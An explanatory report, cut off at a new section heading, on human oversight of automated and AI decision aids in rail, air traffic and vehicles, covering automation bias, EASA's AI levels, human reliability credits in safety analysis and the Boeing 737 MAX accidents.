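Suppose a long-distance train with 400 passengers and a regional train with 150 are both late, and the next station has only one free platform. The regional train can be there at 14:05 and the long-distance train at 14:06. Each occupies the platform for 4 minutes. If the regional train goes first, the long-distance train waits 3 minutes outside the station, which adds 3 × 400 = 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay. If the long-distance train goes first, the regional train waits 5 minutes, which adds 5 × 150 = 750. The software therefore recommends sending the long-distance train first.

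But 60 of the regional passengers want to catch an hourly train that leaves at 14:12, and they need 4 minutes to walk to it. If their train arrives at 14:10, they miss the connection and lose an hour each. The recommendation then actually causes a delay of 90 × 5 + 60 × 60 = 4,050 passenger-minutes. The dispatcher can reject it and send the regional train first, or edit it by holding the connecting train and its 200 passengers for 2 minutes. The edit reduces the delay to 750 + 400 = 1,150 passenger-minutes.

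The choice also depends on when the long-distance train really arrives. The table gives the cost of each plan in passenger-minutes.

| Plan | Arrives 14:04 | Arrives 14:06 | Arrives 14:08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance train first, connection leaves on time | 450 | 4,050 | 4,230 |
| Long-distance train first, connection waits if necessary | 450 | 1,150 | 1,850 |
| Regional train first | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 |

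At the predicted arrival time, the edited plan and the regional-first plan are nearly tied, so a two-minute error in the forecast can change which is better. To judge the recommendation, the dispatcher has to see the range of likely arrival times, the score of the second-best plan, and which factors the software counted. A display that shows only "long-distance train first" and a score doesn't reveal that the calculation ignored the connection.

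The dispatcher also needs to see how much time is left to decide. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The paper introduces the concept for power grids, but it applies equally well to trains. If the regional train arrives at 14:05 and the dispatcher must set the route 2 minutes before that, the last time to decide is 14:03. A warning at 13:55 leaves eight minutes, enough to ask station staff about the connection, but if the warning comes at 14:02, the dispatcher has one minute and will probably accept the recommendation without checking it.

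### A research programme for railways and airspace

Mussi and colleagues include staff of the German and Swiss railways and of NAV Portugal, which manages Portuguese air traffic. Their article makes proposals and reports no experiment, but it shows what operators want from such systems.

It describes two designs for railways. In the more automated one, the AI detects problems, reschedules trains and carries out the changes itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the joint design, the dispatcher and the AI both watch the traffic and propose solutions, and each can test the other's proposals. In the platform example, the dispatcher could enter "regional train first" and see the negative effects of that plan.

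In the air traffic case, a supervisor splits busy sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers manage, and merges quiet ones. Supervisors plan these changes an hour or two ahead, or make them within minutes if, for example, a controller falls ill. They currently do this without integrated decision support. The proposed AI would predict when a change is needed, show the new sectors on a map and learn from what supervisors accept or alter. In the simplest version, the supervisor evaluates each suggestion. Under "management by consent", the AI makes the change once the supervisor approves. In the most automated version, the AI acts first and the supervisor can only revise the result.

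Mussi and colleagues want developers to make the advice easier to check by breaking large decisions into smaller ones instead of relying on one opaque model. Separate AI agents could each handle one region, as railway control centres already do. A layered system could first propose a goal, such as relieving congestion in one zone, and then list which trains to divert and when. Developers could also build known safety rules into the system, so it has less to learn.

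Their proposals for the human side are more unusual. They argue that an explanation alone often isn't enough because users still have to take it on trust, so people should be able to explore the system's behaviour themselves. They also want the work left to people to form a meaningful job, with feedback on how decisions turned out. They think many current decision aids do the opposite and add monotonous monitoring. These aims are sensible, but it hasn't yet been shown that dispatchers who work this way make better decisions.

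### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how decisions and authority are divided between the AI and its user. Its March 2024 concept paper sets out six categories, from 1A to 3B, and builds on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. The examples in the table are invented.

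| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Predicts that two aircraft will pass too close |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Ranks three solutions; the controller picks one and radios it |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts under the user's direction | Full | Sends the instruction the controller picked |
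| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Resolves some conflicts itself and shifts work to or from the controller as traffic changes |
| 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts; the user can override after an alert | Limited | Separates all traffic and alerts a controller to trouble |
| 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts alone | None | Separates all traffic with no controller |

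EASA defines "cooperation" and "collaboration" more narrowly than everyday speech does. In cooperation, the AI helps the user "accomplish his or her own goal". The division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the AI and the user don't need to share an understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the AI and the user work toward a shared goal and can change their strategy and the division of tasks in real time, which makes communication essential. EASA's example is a descent in which the AI manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA writes of shared awareness for ease of reading, but notes that an AI system has only a "representation" of the situation.

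A system is at EASA's Level 1B if the controller clicks "accept" and then gives the instruction by radio, and at Level 2A if the click itself sends the instruction. EASA's text isn't entirely consistent here, because one note also allows automatic action at Level 1, but EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. Like the SAE levels for cars, EASA's levels do not measure the quality of the controller's judgment, which may be the same in both cases.

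Most tools that developers are now demonstrating seem to belong at Level 1. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) mentions digital assistants and software that transcribes radio speech and detects readback errors, in which a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly. Such software points out a discrepancy and leaves the controller to deal with it. In the 2024 paper, EASA also planned to keep AI out of the most critical functions at first. It would accept components trained on labelled examples, but only below the top assurance levels, which apply where a failure would be most serious.

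None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules on November 10, 2025. According to its consultation page, they respond to the EU's AI Act and would give aviation detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September 10 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, was expected in 2026 (AIN, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*) but had still not been published in September. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error.

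### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a machine's wrong advice, as when a dispatcher approves the platform plan without thinking of the connection. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a dispatcher overlooks a conflict.

Professionals make these errors too. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which airline pilots in a simulator received a false message about an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable of their own accord checked the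 automation more often and made fewer errors. A rule that names the dispatcher as responsible may therefore do little by itself to prevent such errors.

The opposite error is to reject good advice. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even when it forecast better than they did. In a later study by the same team, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This is a reason to let dispatchers edit a plan, not just accept or refuse it.

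Controllers may also reject advice because they would have solved the problem differently. In 2016, Carl Westin and colleagues published an experiment with 16 professional air traffic controllers. Some of the "automated" solutions were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, and faster. Software that imitates each controller would probably be popular, but it would repeat the controller's habits and help less when a second view would be useful.

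Even rare rejections of good advice can cancel the benefit of human checking. Suppose the AI recommends the right plan 90% of the time. The dispatcher accepts 95% of its good recommendations, rejects 40% of its bad ones, and finds the right plan after 80% of those justified rejections. If every good plan the dispatcher rejects gives way to a worse one, the pair is right in

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.887

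or 88.7% of cases, slightly less than the AI alone. To break even, the dispatcher would have to reject at least 56% of the bad recommendations.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

This result is common in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experimental studies, comparing people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the combination would beat the better partner in about 44 of 100 random comparisons.

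Human-AI combinations showed performance losses in tasks that involved making a decision. They did better in tasks that involved creating content, although the gain there was not clearly different from zero. Choosing among ranked plans for a platform is a decision task.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task made a larger difference. Adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person worsened it by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are better at a task are presumably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

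*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a newer meta-analysis with a result in the same direction. AI agents find, screen and analyse the studies under a preregistered protocol, and they keep the analysis updated. Its estimate for the same comparison is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result is weak evidence that combinations are getting worse. With so little human involvement, the agents may also misread studies without anyone noticing.

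The analysis doesn't justify removing either people or AI from control rooms. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it, which is the relevant comparison for a railway whose dispatchers now work unaided. Most participants also weren't professionals making decisions in their own field. But the analysis does mean that a company adding a human check to a good AI system can't assume the check improves decisions. It could test this by replaying past disruptions with dispatchers alone, the software alone and both together.

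### What a better display can do

Showing pilots the AI's confidence helped them in at least one realistic test. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls due to ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, ordinary participants predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Confidence scores helped them judge when to trust the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. A person who learns that the AI is unsure also needs some way to make a better decision, as the pilots could by feeling how the aircraft responded.

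Explaining recommendations has helped less than one might expect. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve results more than a confidence score did. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly affected whether the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. An explanation probably helps most when the user can check it against something. For example, "This plan assumes no connecting passengers" lets a dispatcher find the mistake in seconds, while "The long-distance train has more passengers" is true and sounds convincing but does not reveal the mistake.

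Offering several options can help if the AI offers more of them when it is less certain. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave people lists of possible answers in classification tasks. People were more accurate when the lists grew longer with the AI's uncertainty than when the lists had a fixed length, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often. In the platform example, such a system would offer two plans because the forecast doesn't show which is better, and one plan if the long-distance train were certain to be early. It is uncertain how well this result applies to dispatching, because a timetable problem has no single correct label and the list may omit the best plan.

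The most direct way to counter automation bias is to ask for the person's own judgment before showing the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice, with 199 participants. Together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. In an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, regardless of whether it was right. The method seems to make people more stubborn as well as more careful. It also takes time, so a control room might reserve it for training and for a sample of decisions with several minutes to spare.

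An experiment with 32 professional pilots gives reason to question whether AI should recommend a decision at all. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport. One design recommended airports once a problem arose, while another continuously evaluated the pilots' options during the flight without recommending one. Pilots decided faster when they had both, and continuous support made them think more about matters the system did not cover. For the dispatcher, continuous support would mean a screen that shows which connections are at risk long before two trains need the same platform. This approach seems the most promising of these designs because it gives people the knowledge they need to disagree with the system, though the evidence comes from a single study.

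### When approval becomes a formality

Developers often stress that the person decides. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial writes of a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." EASA, however, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

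Approval is a formality if the person could not have reached a different conclusion, or could not have acted on it. Often the person lacks time. If a system issues 40 recommendations an hour and each takes 90 seconds to check, checking them all takes the whole hour. Approval is also a formality if the dispatcher sees only what the AI selected, because the screen then shows no independent information to check the recommendation against. Incentives can have the same effect less visibly. If rejecting a plan requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, or if managers blame dispatchers only for delays that follow a rejection, most people will learn to accept.

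The software's log can show whether dispatchers reject poor advice, but a high acceptance rate is not enough to judge by, because dispatchers should accept good advice. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations in a month, and reviewers later judge 920 of them good and 80 poor. In the first room, dispatchers accepted 911 of the good recommendations and 78 of the poor ones. Of the plans they approved, 92.1% were good, compared with 92% of all the AI's recommendations, so their review added almost nothing. In the second room, dispatchers also accepted 911 good recommendations but only 24 poor ones, so 97.4% of the approved plans were good. This difference is hard to see in the overall acceptance rates, which were 98.9% and 93.5%.

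The reviewers need to judge each plan on the information available at the time, without knowing what the dispatcher chose. This takes a lot of time, so a railway would review a random sample and use warning signs that are easier to measure to decide where to look more closely. If dispatchers typically accept within two seconds a plan that takes ten seconds to read, they aren't reading it. If they accept equally quickly whether the AI shows 95% confidence or 55%, the confidence display isn't influencing them. If edits become rare over several months, the AI may have improved or people may have stopped trying, and reviewers can use the sample to tell which. If there are too few poor plans for a reliable estimate, the railway can insert some into simulator sessions, where they delay no real train.

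Mussi and colleagues suggest that AI could "mirror" people's decision patterns back to them so that they notice their own biases. Logs of which AI plans people accept or reject would suit this well, provided managers don't set a target for the rejection rate. A dispatcher who knows the company expects a 5% rejection rate can meet it by rejecting every twentieth plan, regardless of merit.

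## How much risk reduction a human can be credited with

A company that keeps a monitor, a dispatcher or a fallback driver usually counts on that person to prevent some of the accidents the machine would otherwise cause. Safety engineers express this as a credit. Crediting a person with a risk reduction factor of 10 means assuming that they stop nine out of ten dangerous errors. The basic calculation is

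accident rate = rate of dangerous machine errors × probability that the person fails to stop one, given that it occurs

The second factor is the person's miss rate. It changes with the machine, though engineers often treat it as a fixed property of the person.

### When the machine improves and the person doesn't

Suppose an automated yard truck makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, and its human supervisor misses 10% of these errors. A software upgrade then makes the errors 100 times rarer. With so few to catch, the supervisor checks less and misses half of them.

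| Case | Errors per hour | Miss rate | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10⁻³ | 10% | 10⁻⁴ |
| New software, as forecast | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
| New software, in practice | 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The upgrade is still well worthwhile because it makes accidents 20 times rarer. But the forecast was that they would become 100 times rarer, so the real risk is five times what the company told its insurer. These numbers are invented, though experiments on missed failures support the direction of the change.

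The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much worse a person's monitoring can get. A person who used to miss 10% of errors can become at most ten times worse, so this upgrade would still cut accidents at least tenfold even if they stopped looking altogether. Someone who used to miss only 1% could become 100 times worse, which would cancel the upgrade's benefit. A safety calculation that assumes a very low miss rate can therefore underestimate accidents by a larger factor.

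The miss rate can also rise while the person stays as attentive as before. Suppose the old software made 900 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and the person missed 2% of the obvious errors and 82% of the subtle ones. The person then missed 18 + 82 = 100 of the 1,000 errors, or 10%. If an upgrade removes all the obvious errors, the machine makes a tenth as many errors, but the miss rate rises to 82%. Assuming each missed error causes an accident, accidents fall only from 100 to 82.

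The words "given that it occurs" matter for a similar reason. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of errors in clear weather and 60% in fog, and the yard has fog 5% of the time. Averaged over all hours, the miss rate is 4.9%. But if 80% of the truck's errors happen in fog, the rate that belongs in the equation is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 48%. A trial on sunny afternoons would measure only 2%, understating the miss rate by a factor of about 24.

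### Human reliability analysis

Engineers in the nuclear industry have estimated miss rates for decades, using methods called human reliability analysis. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in a draft handbook for US nuclear regulators. The analyst breaks a task into steps, gives each step a human error probability, and combines the probabilities.

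In the yard, a monitor who hears an alarm has to notice it, work out which truck it concerns and press the right stop button. If the steps fail 5%, 2% and 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. The analyst then adjusts the figures for what the field calls performance shaping factors, such as time pressure, stress, training and the quality of the display. If a shortage of time made the first step four times as likely to fail, the total would rise to about 22%.

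The hardest part is combining error rates for steps, or people, that influence each other. Suppose two people check the same truck before it leaves the dock, and each misses a loose trailer coupling 1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴). But both may miss it more often than that, because the second checker may look at the same badly lit coupling, or look less carefully because a colleague has already approved it.

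THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. At each level, the second checker's failure probability, given that the first has failed, lies somewhere between the ordinary value p and certainty:

probability of second failure = a + (1 − a)p

The weight a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. For high dependence, the formula simplifies to (1 + p)/2. The table applies the formula to the two checkers.

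| Dependence | Second checker misses, if the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

At high dependence, the pair misses about 5 in 1,000 loose couplings, 50 times as many as if their checks were independent. The second checker catches only half of the loose couplings the first one misses. Training the second checker better hardly helps, because even someone who would never miss a loose coupling when working alone would still miss half of those a colleague had missed.

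These weights look more precise than they are. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gives no technical basis for them and recommends revising them once data become available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators who were raising the power of a simulated reactor. In one pair of tasks, four of 12 students failed the first and one of those four also failed the second. If the ordinary failure probability is assumed to be 0.001, the weight is about 25%. Across eight pairs of tasks, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, so several pairs were more dependent than THERP's "high" level. But each estimate depends on only one or two double failures. One failure in four is statistically compatible with a true rate from under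 1% to about 80%.

Dependence was also about 26 percentage points lower when the two tasks used different areas of the display. This finding is preliminary and concerns one person doing two tasks, but it fits the common-sense advice to give a second checker a different view of the problem. The team studied students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator, which makes it hard to measure how professionals fail.

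The same correction should apply between a person and a machine, because a remote agent relies on the truck's own cameras and may see the software's answer first. Multiplying the machine's error rate by the agent's separately measured miss rate would wrongly treat the two as independent, as in the case of multiplying 0.01 by 0.01.

### Ten times safer, if someone answers the alarm

In a layer of protection analysis, engineers at chemical plants and refineries list the independent barriers between a fault and an accident and give each a probability of failure on demand. For an operator who responds to an alarm, they commonly use 0.1, which reduces the calculated risk by a factor of 10.

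The rules also become stricter above a factor of 10. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, treats an alarm with a claimed factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity function. Above 10, the alarm and the operator's response together count as a safety instrumented system under BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard IEC 61511. HSE's guidance for inspectors explains that the standard largely doesn't apply below its lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1. EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, states in its definition *Safety Related Alarm* that to claim a factor above 10, the whole function, including the operator's part, must fail less than 10% of the time.

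The operator therefore gets only part of that 10%. Suppose the sensor fails to detect the problem 2% of the time, the alarm panel fails 1% of the time, and the operator fails to respond correctly 7% of the time. Together they fail in

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.93 ≈ 0.098

or 9.8% of cases, which just earns the factor of 10.

Better equipment adds little once the person is the weakest part. If the plant installed a sensor and panel that together failed once in 1,000 demands, the risk reduction factor would rise only to about 14. For the factor to reach 100, the operator would have to fail less than 1% of the time. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes a long-running debate over whether separate sensors, a dedicated alarm panel and a highly reliable controller could justify a larger credit. Many designers are uncomfortable with a larger credit, and the arithmetic supports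 them, because none of this equipment changes how often a person misreads an alarm.

Not all companies use the common figure of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some give alarms no credit, while others allow a risk reduction factor of 100.

A plant can earn credit only if the alarm warns of one specific event and calls for a specific action. The alarm must also be independent of the fault it guards against, since a level alarm is useless if it relies on the same broken sensor that caused the tank to overfill. Rockwell Automation, which sells such systems, adds that the plant must test the alarm and its instruments often enough to know that they work. HSE expects more documentation, maintenance and operator training than ordinary alarms require.

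The operator also needs enough time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates how long the operator needs to decide and act, and checks whether a credit of 0.1 is justified. Suppose a tank will overflow 15 minutes after the alarm. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 3 to find the cause, and 6 to walk to the valve and close it, and the flow stops a minute later. That leaves 4 minutes to spare. If the alarm arrives among 50 others and the operator takes 6 minutes to notice it, the response takes 16 minutes and the tank overflows, even if the operator does every step correctly.

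Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) argues that "operator error" is often the wrong label when the cause is a badly designed alarm system, with nuisance alarms or floods of simultaneous ones. A plant whose operators hear 200 meaningless alarms a shift shouldn't claim the standard risk reduction credit for them, however well they are trained.

HSE's guidance does not set a figure for operator reliability, and it warns that methods for estimating one need expert users and are prone to user error. The conventional 0.1 probability of failure applies to a trained person with a clear alarm and minutes to act. A yard monitor who must spot an unannounced fault within 5 seconds meets none of those conditions, so the convention does not justify crediting this monitor with a risk reduction factor of 10.

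### Controllability in ISO 26262

Carmakers give drivers a similar credit under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as a steering motor that pulls to one side. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm, which the standard calls controllability.

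Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lightest requirements to D for the strictest. The table shows how the ASIL changes with controllability alone, for a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

| Class | People who can avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B |
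| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D |

Moving from C3 to C2 raises the target for dangerous random hardware failures from fewer than 10⁻⁸ to fewer than 10⁻⁷ an hour. The manufacturer is therefore allowed to build a part that fails ten times as often, on the assumption that drivers will cope. If half of them can't, the accident rate could be ten times as high as if the manufacturer had not counted on them.

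Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, identifies several ways in which this rating can make a design look safer than it is. Engineers can lower the required level without changing the car by dividing driving into very specific situations, each of them rare. ISO 26262 also assumes a driver in good condition, so the rating doesn't account for drowsiness or alcohol. That assumption fails for some drivers, including the impaired driver in the fatal BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. A car may also brake unnecessarily because its software misread a shadow. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the standard doesn't clearly cover this case, though the driver faces much the same problem as after a hardware fault.

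### Twenty drivers out of twenty

To show that 90% or 99% of drivers can control a fault, a manufacturer usually recruits ordinary drivers, triggers the fault in a simulator or on a test track, and counts how many avoid a crash. A European code of practice accepts 20 successes out of 20 as evidence for class C2.

Twenty drivers are a small sample. If the true share of drivers who can cope is q, the chance that n drivers in a row all succeed is qⁿ. Ruling out a given q with 95% confidence requires that chance to be at most 5%. For 20 drivers, q²⁰ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.86. A perfect result therefore supports a claim that at least about 86% of drivers can cope, which is less than the 90% that defines C2. Weitzel notes that engineers consider this sufficient.

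*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), by researchers at BMW, applies this calculation to different targets. The table gives sample sizes calculated by the same method. The last column shows how often a design that exactly 99% of drivers can control would pass the test if no failures were allowed.

| Share to demonstrate | Drivers needed, no failures | Drivers needed, one failure | Chance that a 99% design passes with no failures |
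|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 87% |
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 83% |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5% |

A design that just meets the 99% target would fail the 299-driver test 19 times out of 20. A design would have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing; at 99.9%, it would pass about 74% of the time. The BMW researchers consider studies with more than 100 participants impossible in practice, so user tests can't normally establish class C1.

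Sometimes one driver fails for a reason that has little to do with the car, such as misunderstanding the instructions. The researchers suggest recruiting 59 people from the start, which allows four failures and still supports 85%. They advise against adding ten more drivers after a disappointing result, since anyone who keeps recruiting until the result is good enough will eventually get a pass.

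A raw percentage can be misleading. US guidelines on driver distraction require 21 of 24 participants to meet the criteria for where they look. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it only supports the claim that about 70% of all drivers would meet the criteria.

Where user tests are impractical, manufacturers turn to expert judgement. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared experts with ordinary participants in a vehicle simulator and found no advantage for the experts. The study covered only one group of experts, so its result isn't conclusive. Still, manufacturers rely on experts most for C1, where the claim of controllability is strongest and user tests are least able to check it.

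These calculations all assume that the test drivers resemble drivers on the road. But people in a simulator are awake, sober and expecting something to happen, and testing more of them does not correct for this.

### Controllability without a driver

A driverless vehicle can't claim this credit for a driver. The same steering motor that needed ASIL B with a driver may need ASIL D without one. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) describes this as a burden for suppliers of parts unrelated to the automation, because stricter requirements raise costs and make existing parts harder to reuse. The complaint is understandable, but the driver was part of the old design's protection, and something has to replace that protection.

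Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, propose two replacements in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition before the fault causes harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to react.

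They grade transferability from T0 (a seamless switch to a full backup) to T3 (no workable fallback), and compare the grade the developer claims with the grade the evidence supports. A developer might claim T1 for a truck because it can pull onto the shoulder. If tests on a stretch with a blocked shoulder support only T2, the developer has to qualify the claim, gather more evidence or keep the truck off that road. They also want the grade to depend on the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a developer couldn't present 20 successes in 20 trials as 100%.

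A safety argument based on predictability still depends on people, but now on people outside the vehicle. If a truck stops abruptly in its lane, the driver behind has to brake. That driver has not been trained for this and may not know that the truck is automated. Shinde and colleagues suggest tests with human observers, which is a sensible start, but such tests would have the same sampling problem.

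### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest recent error of this kind was in aviation. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both aircraft, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor led the flight control function MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

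The NTSB reported in September 2019 that, during development, Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft to relieve the force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

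US certification guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. If Boeing had assumed that crews might fail to respond, it could hardly have justified a function that acted on one sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that caused it. In the accident flights, that fault also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to pick out the stabiliser problem among these warnings, and their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had therefore estimated the miss rate in the risk equation for an easier event than the one the crews faced.

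A warning had come in 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to a September 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within 4 seconds.

The accident reports describe three airline crews who faced this failure. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not identify the cause. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim but then could not move the stabiliser by hand at their airspeed. Three cases are too few to establish a reliable rate, but one success in three is very hard to reconcile with an assumption that crews would nearly always cope.

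A safety assessment has to describe what crews will do rather than what they ought to do, so blaming the pilots is beside the point. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a fault can trigger when they estimate how pilots will respond. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and regulators required simulator training. Comparing the sensors makes erroneous activations rarer, while the activation limit and the training make it more likely that a crew can deal with one.

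### Do the numbers carry over to AI?

Most human error probabilities are based on people working with conventional equipment, often in nuclear plants. Engineers assessing an AI-enabled system have few other figures and disagree about whether they may use these.

There is a reasonable case for applying existing human reliability figures to people who work with AI. People's attention, memory and reaction times don't change when a neural network replaces a relay. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI assistants will reproduce problems long familiar from aviation and process control, including poor vigilance, difficult takeovers, fading skills and automation bias. Human reliability methods can also adjust a standard figure for a poor display or too little time, so an analyst might treat AI as one more condition to adjust for.

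But the article supports carrying over only the kinds of failure, not their frequencies, and it gives no error probabilities. It also mentions that today's AI differs in that it can produce plausible but false output, which matters for the numbers. An operator can learn to recognise a broken gauge because it often sticks or drops to zero, whereas a neural network's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one.

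Software updates cause another difficulty because they can change overnight which errors reach the person, whereas an operator may face the same valve and alarm for 20 years. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, changed how its cars behaved around school buses. The rate at which people miss errors also depends partly on how reliable the machine has seemed, so an analyst can't look it up in a handbook without knowing the machine.

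The old methods' probabilities are open to doubt even in the settings the methods were designed for. THERP's dependence weights rest on little data, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that human factors models predict performance even in conventional control rooms. On balance, the old methods are useful for listing what could go wrong and for showing that two checks are seldom independent, but a company should treat their probabilities as a first guess and replace them with measurements from its own staff and system.

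According to the sampling table, to support a credit of 10 with 95% confidence, a yard would have to insert 29 simulated faults into its monitors' displays and see them catch every one, or 46 with a single miss. The faults should cover different monitors, shifts and weather, because 29 catches in a row by one alert person are little evidence of how the others would perform. Testing also means that monitors see faults more often, so the result holds only while the yard keeps testing at the same rate.

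Justifying a risk reduction credit of 100 would require 299 test faults without a miss. At two a week, testing would take almost three years, and the yard would probably have replaced the software long before then.

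## Building a safety case that includes people

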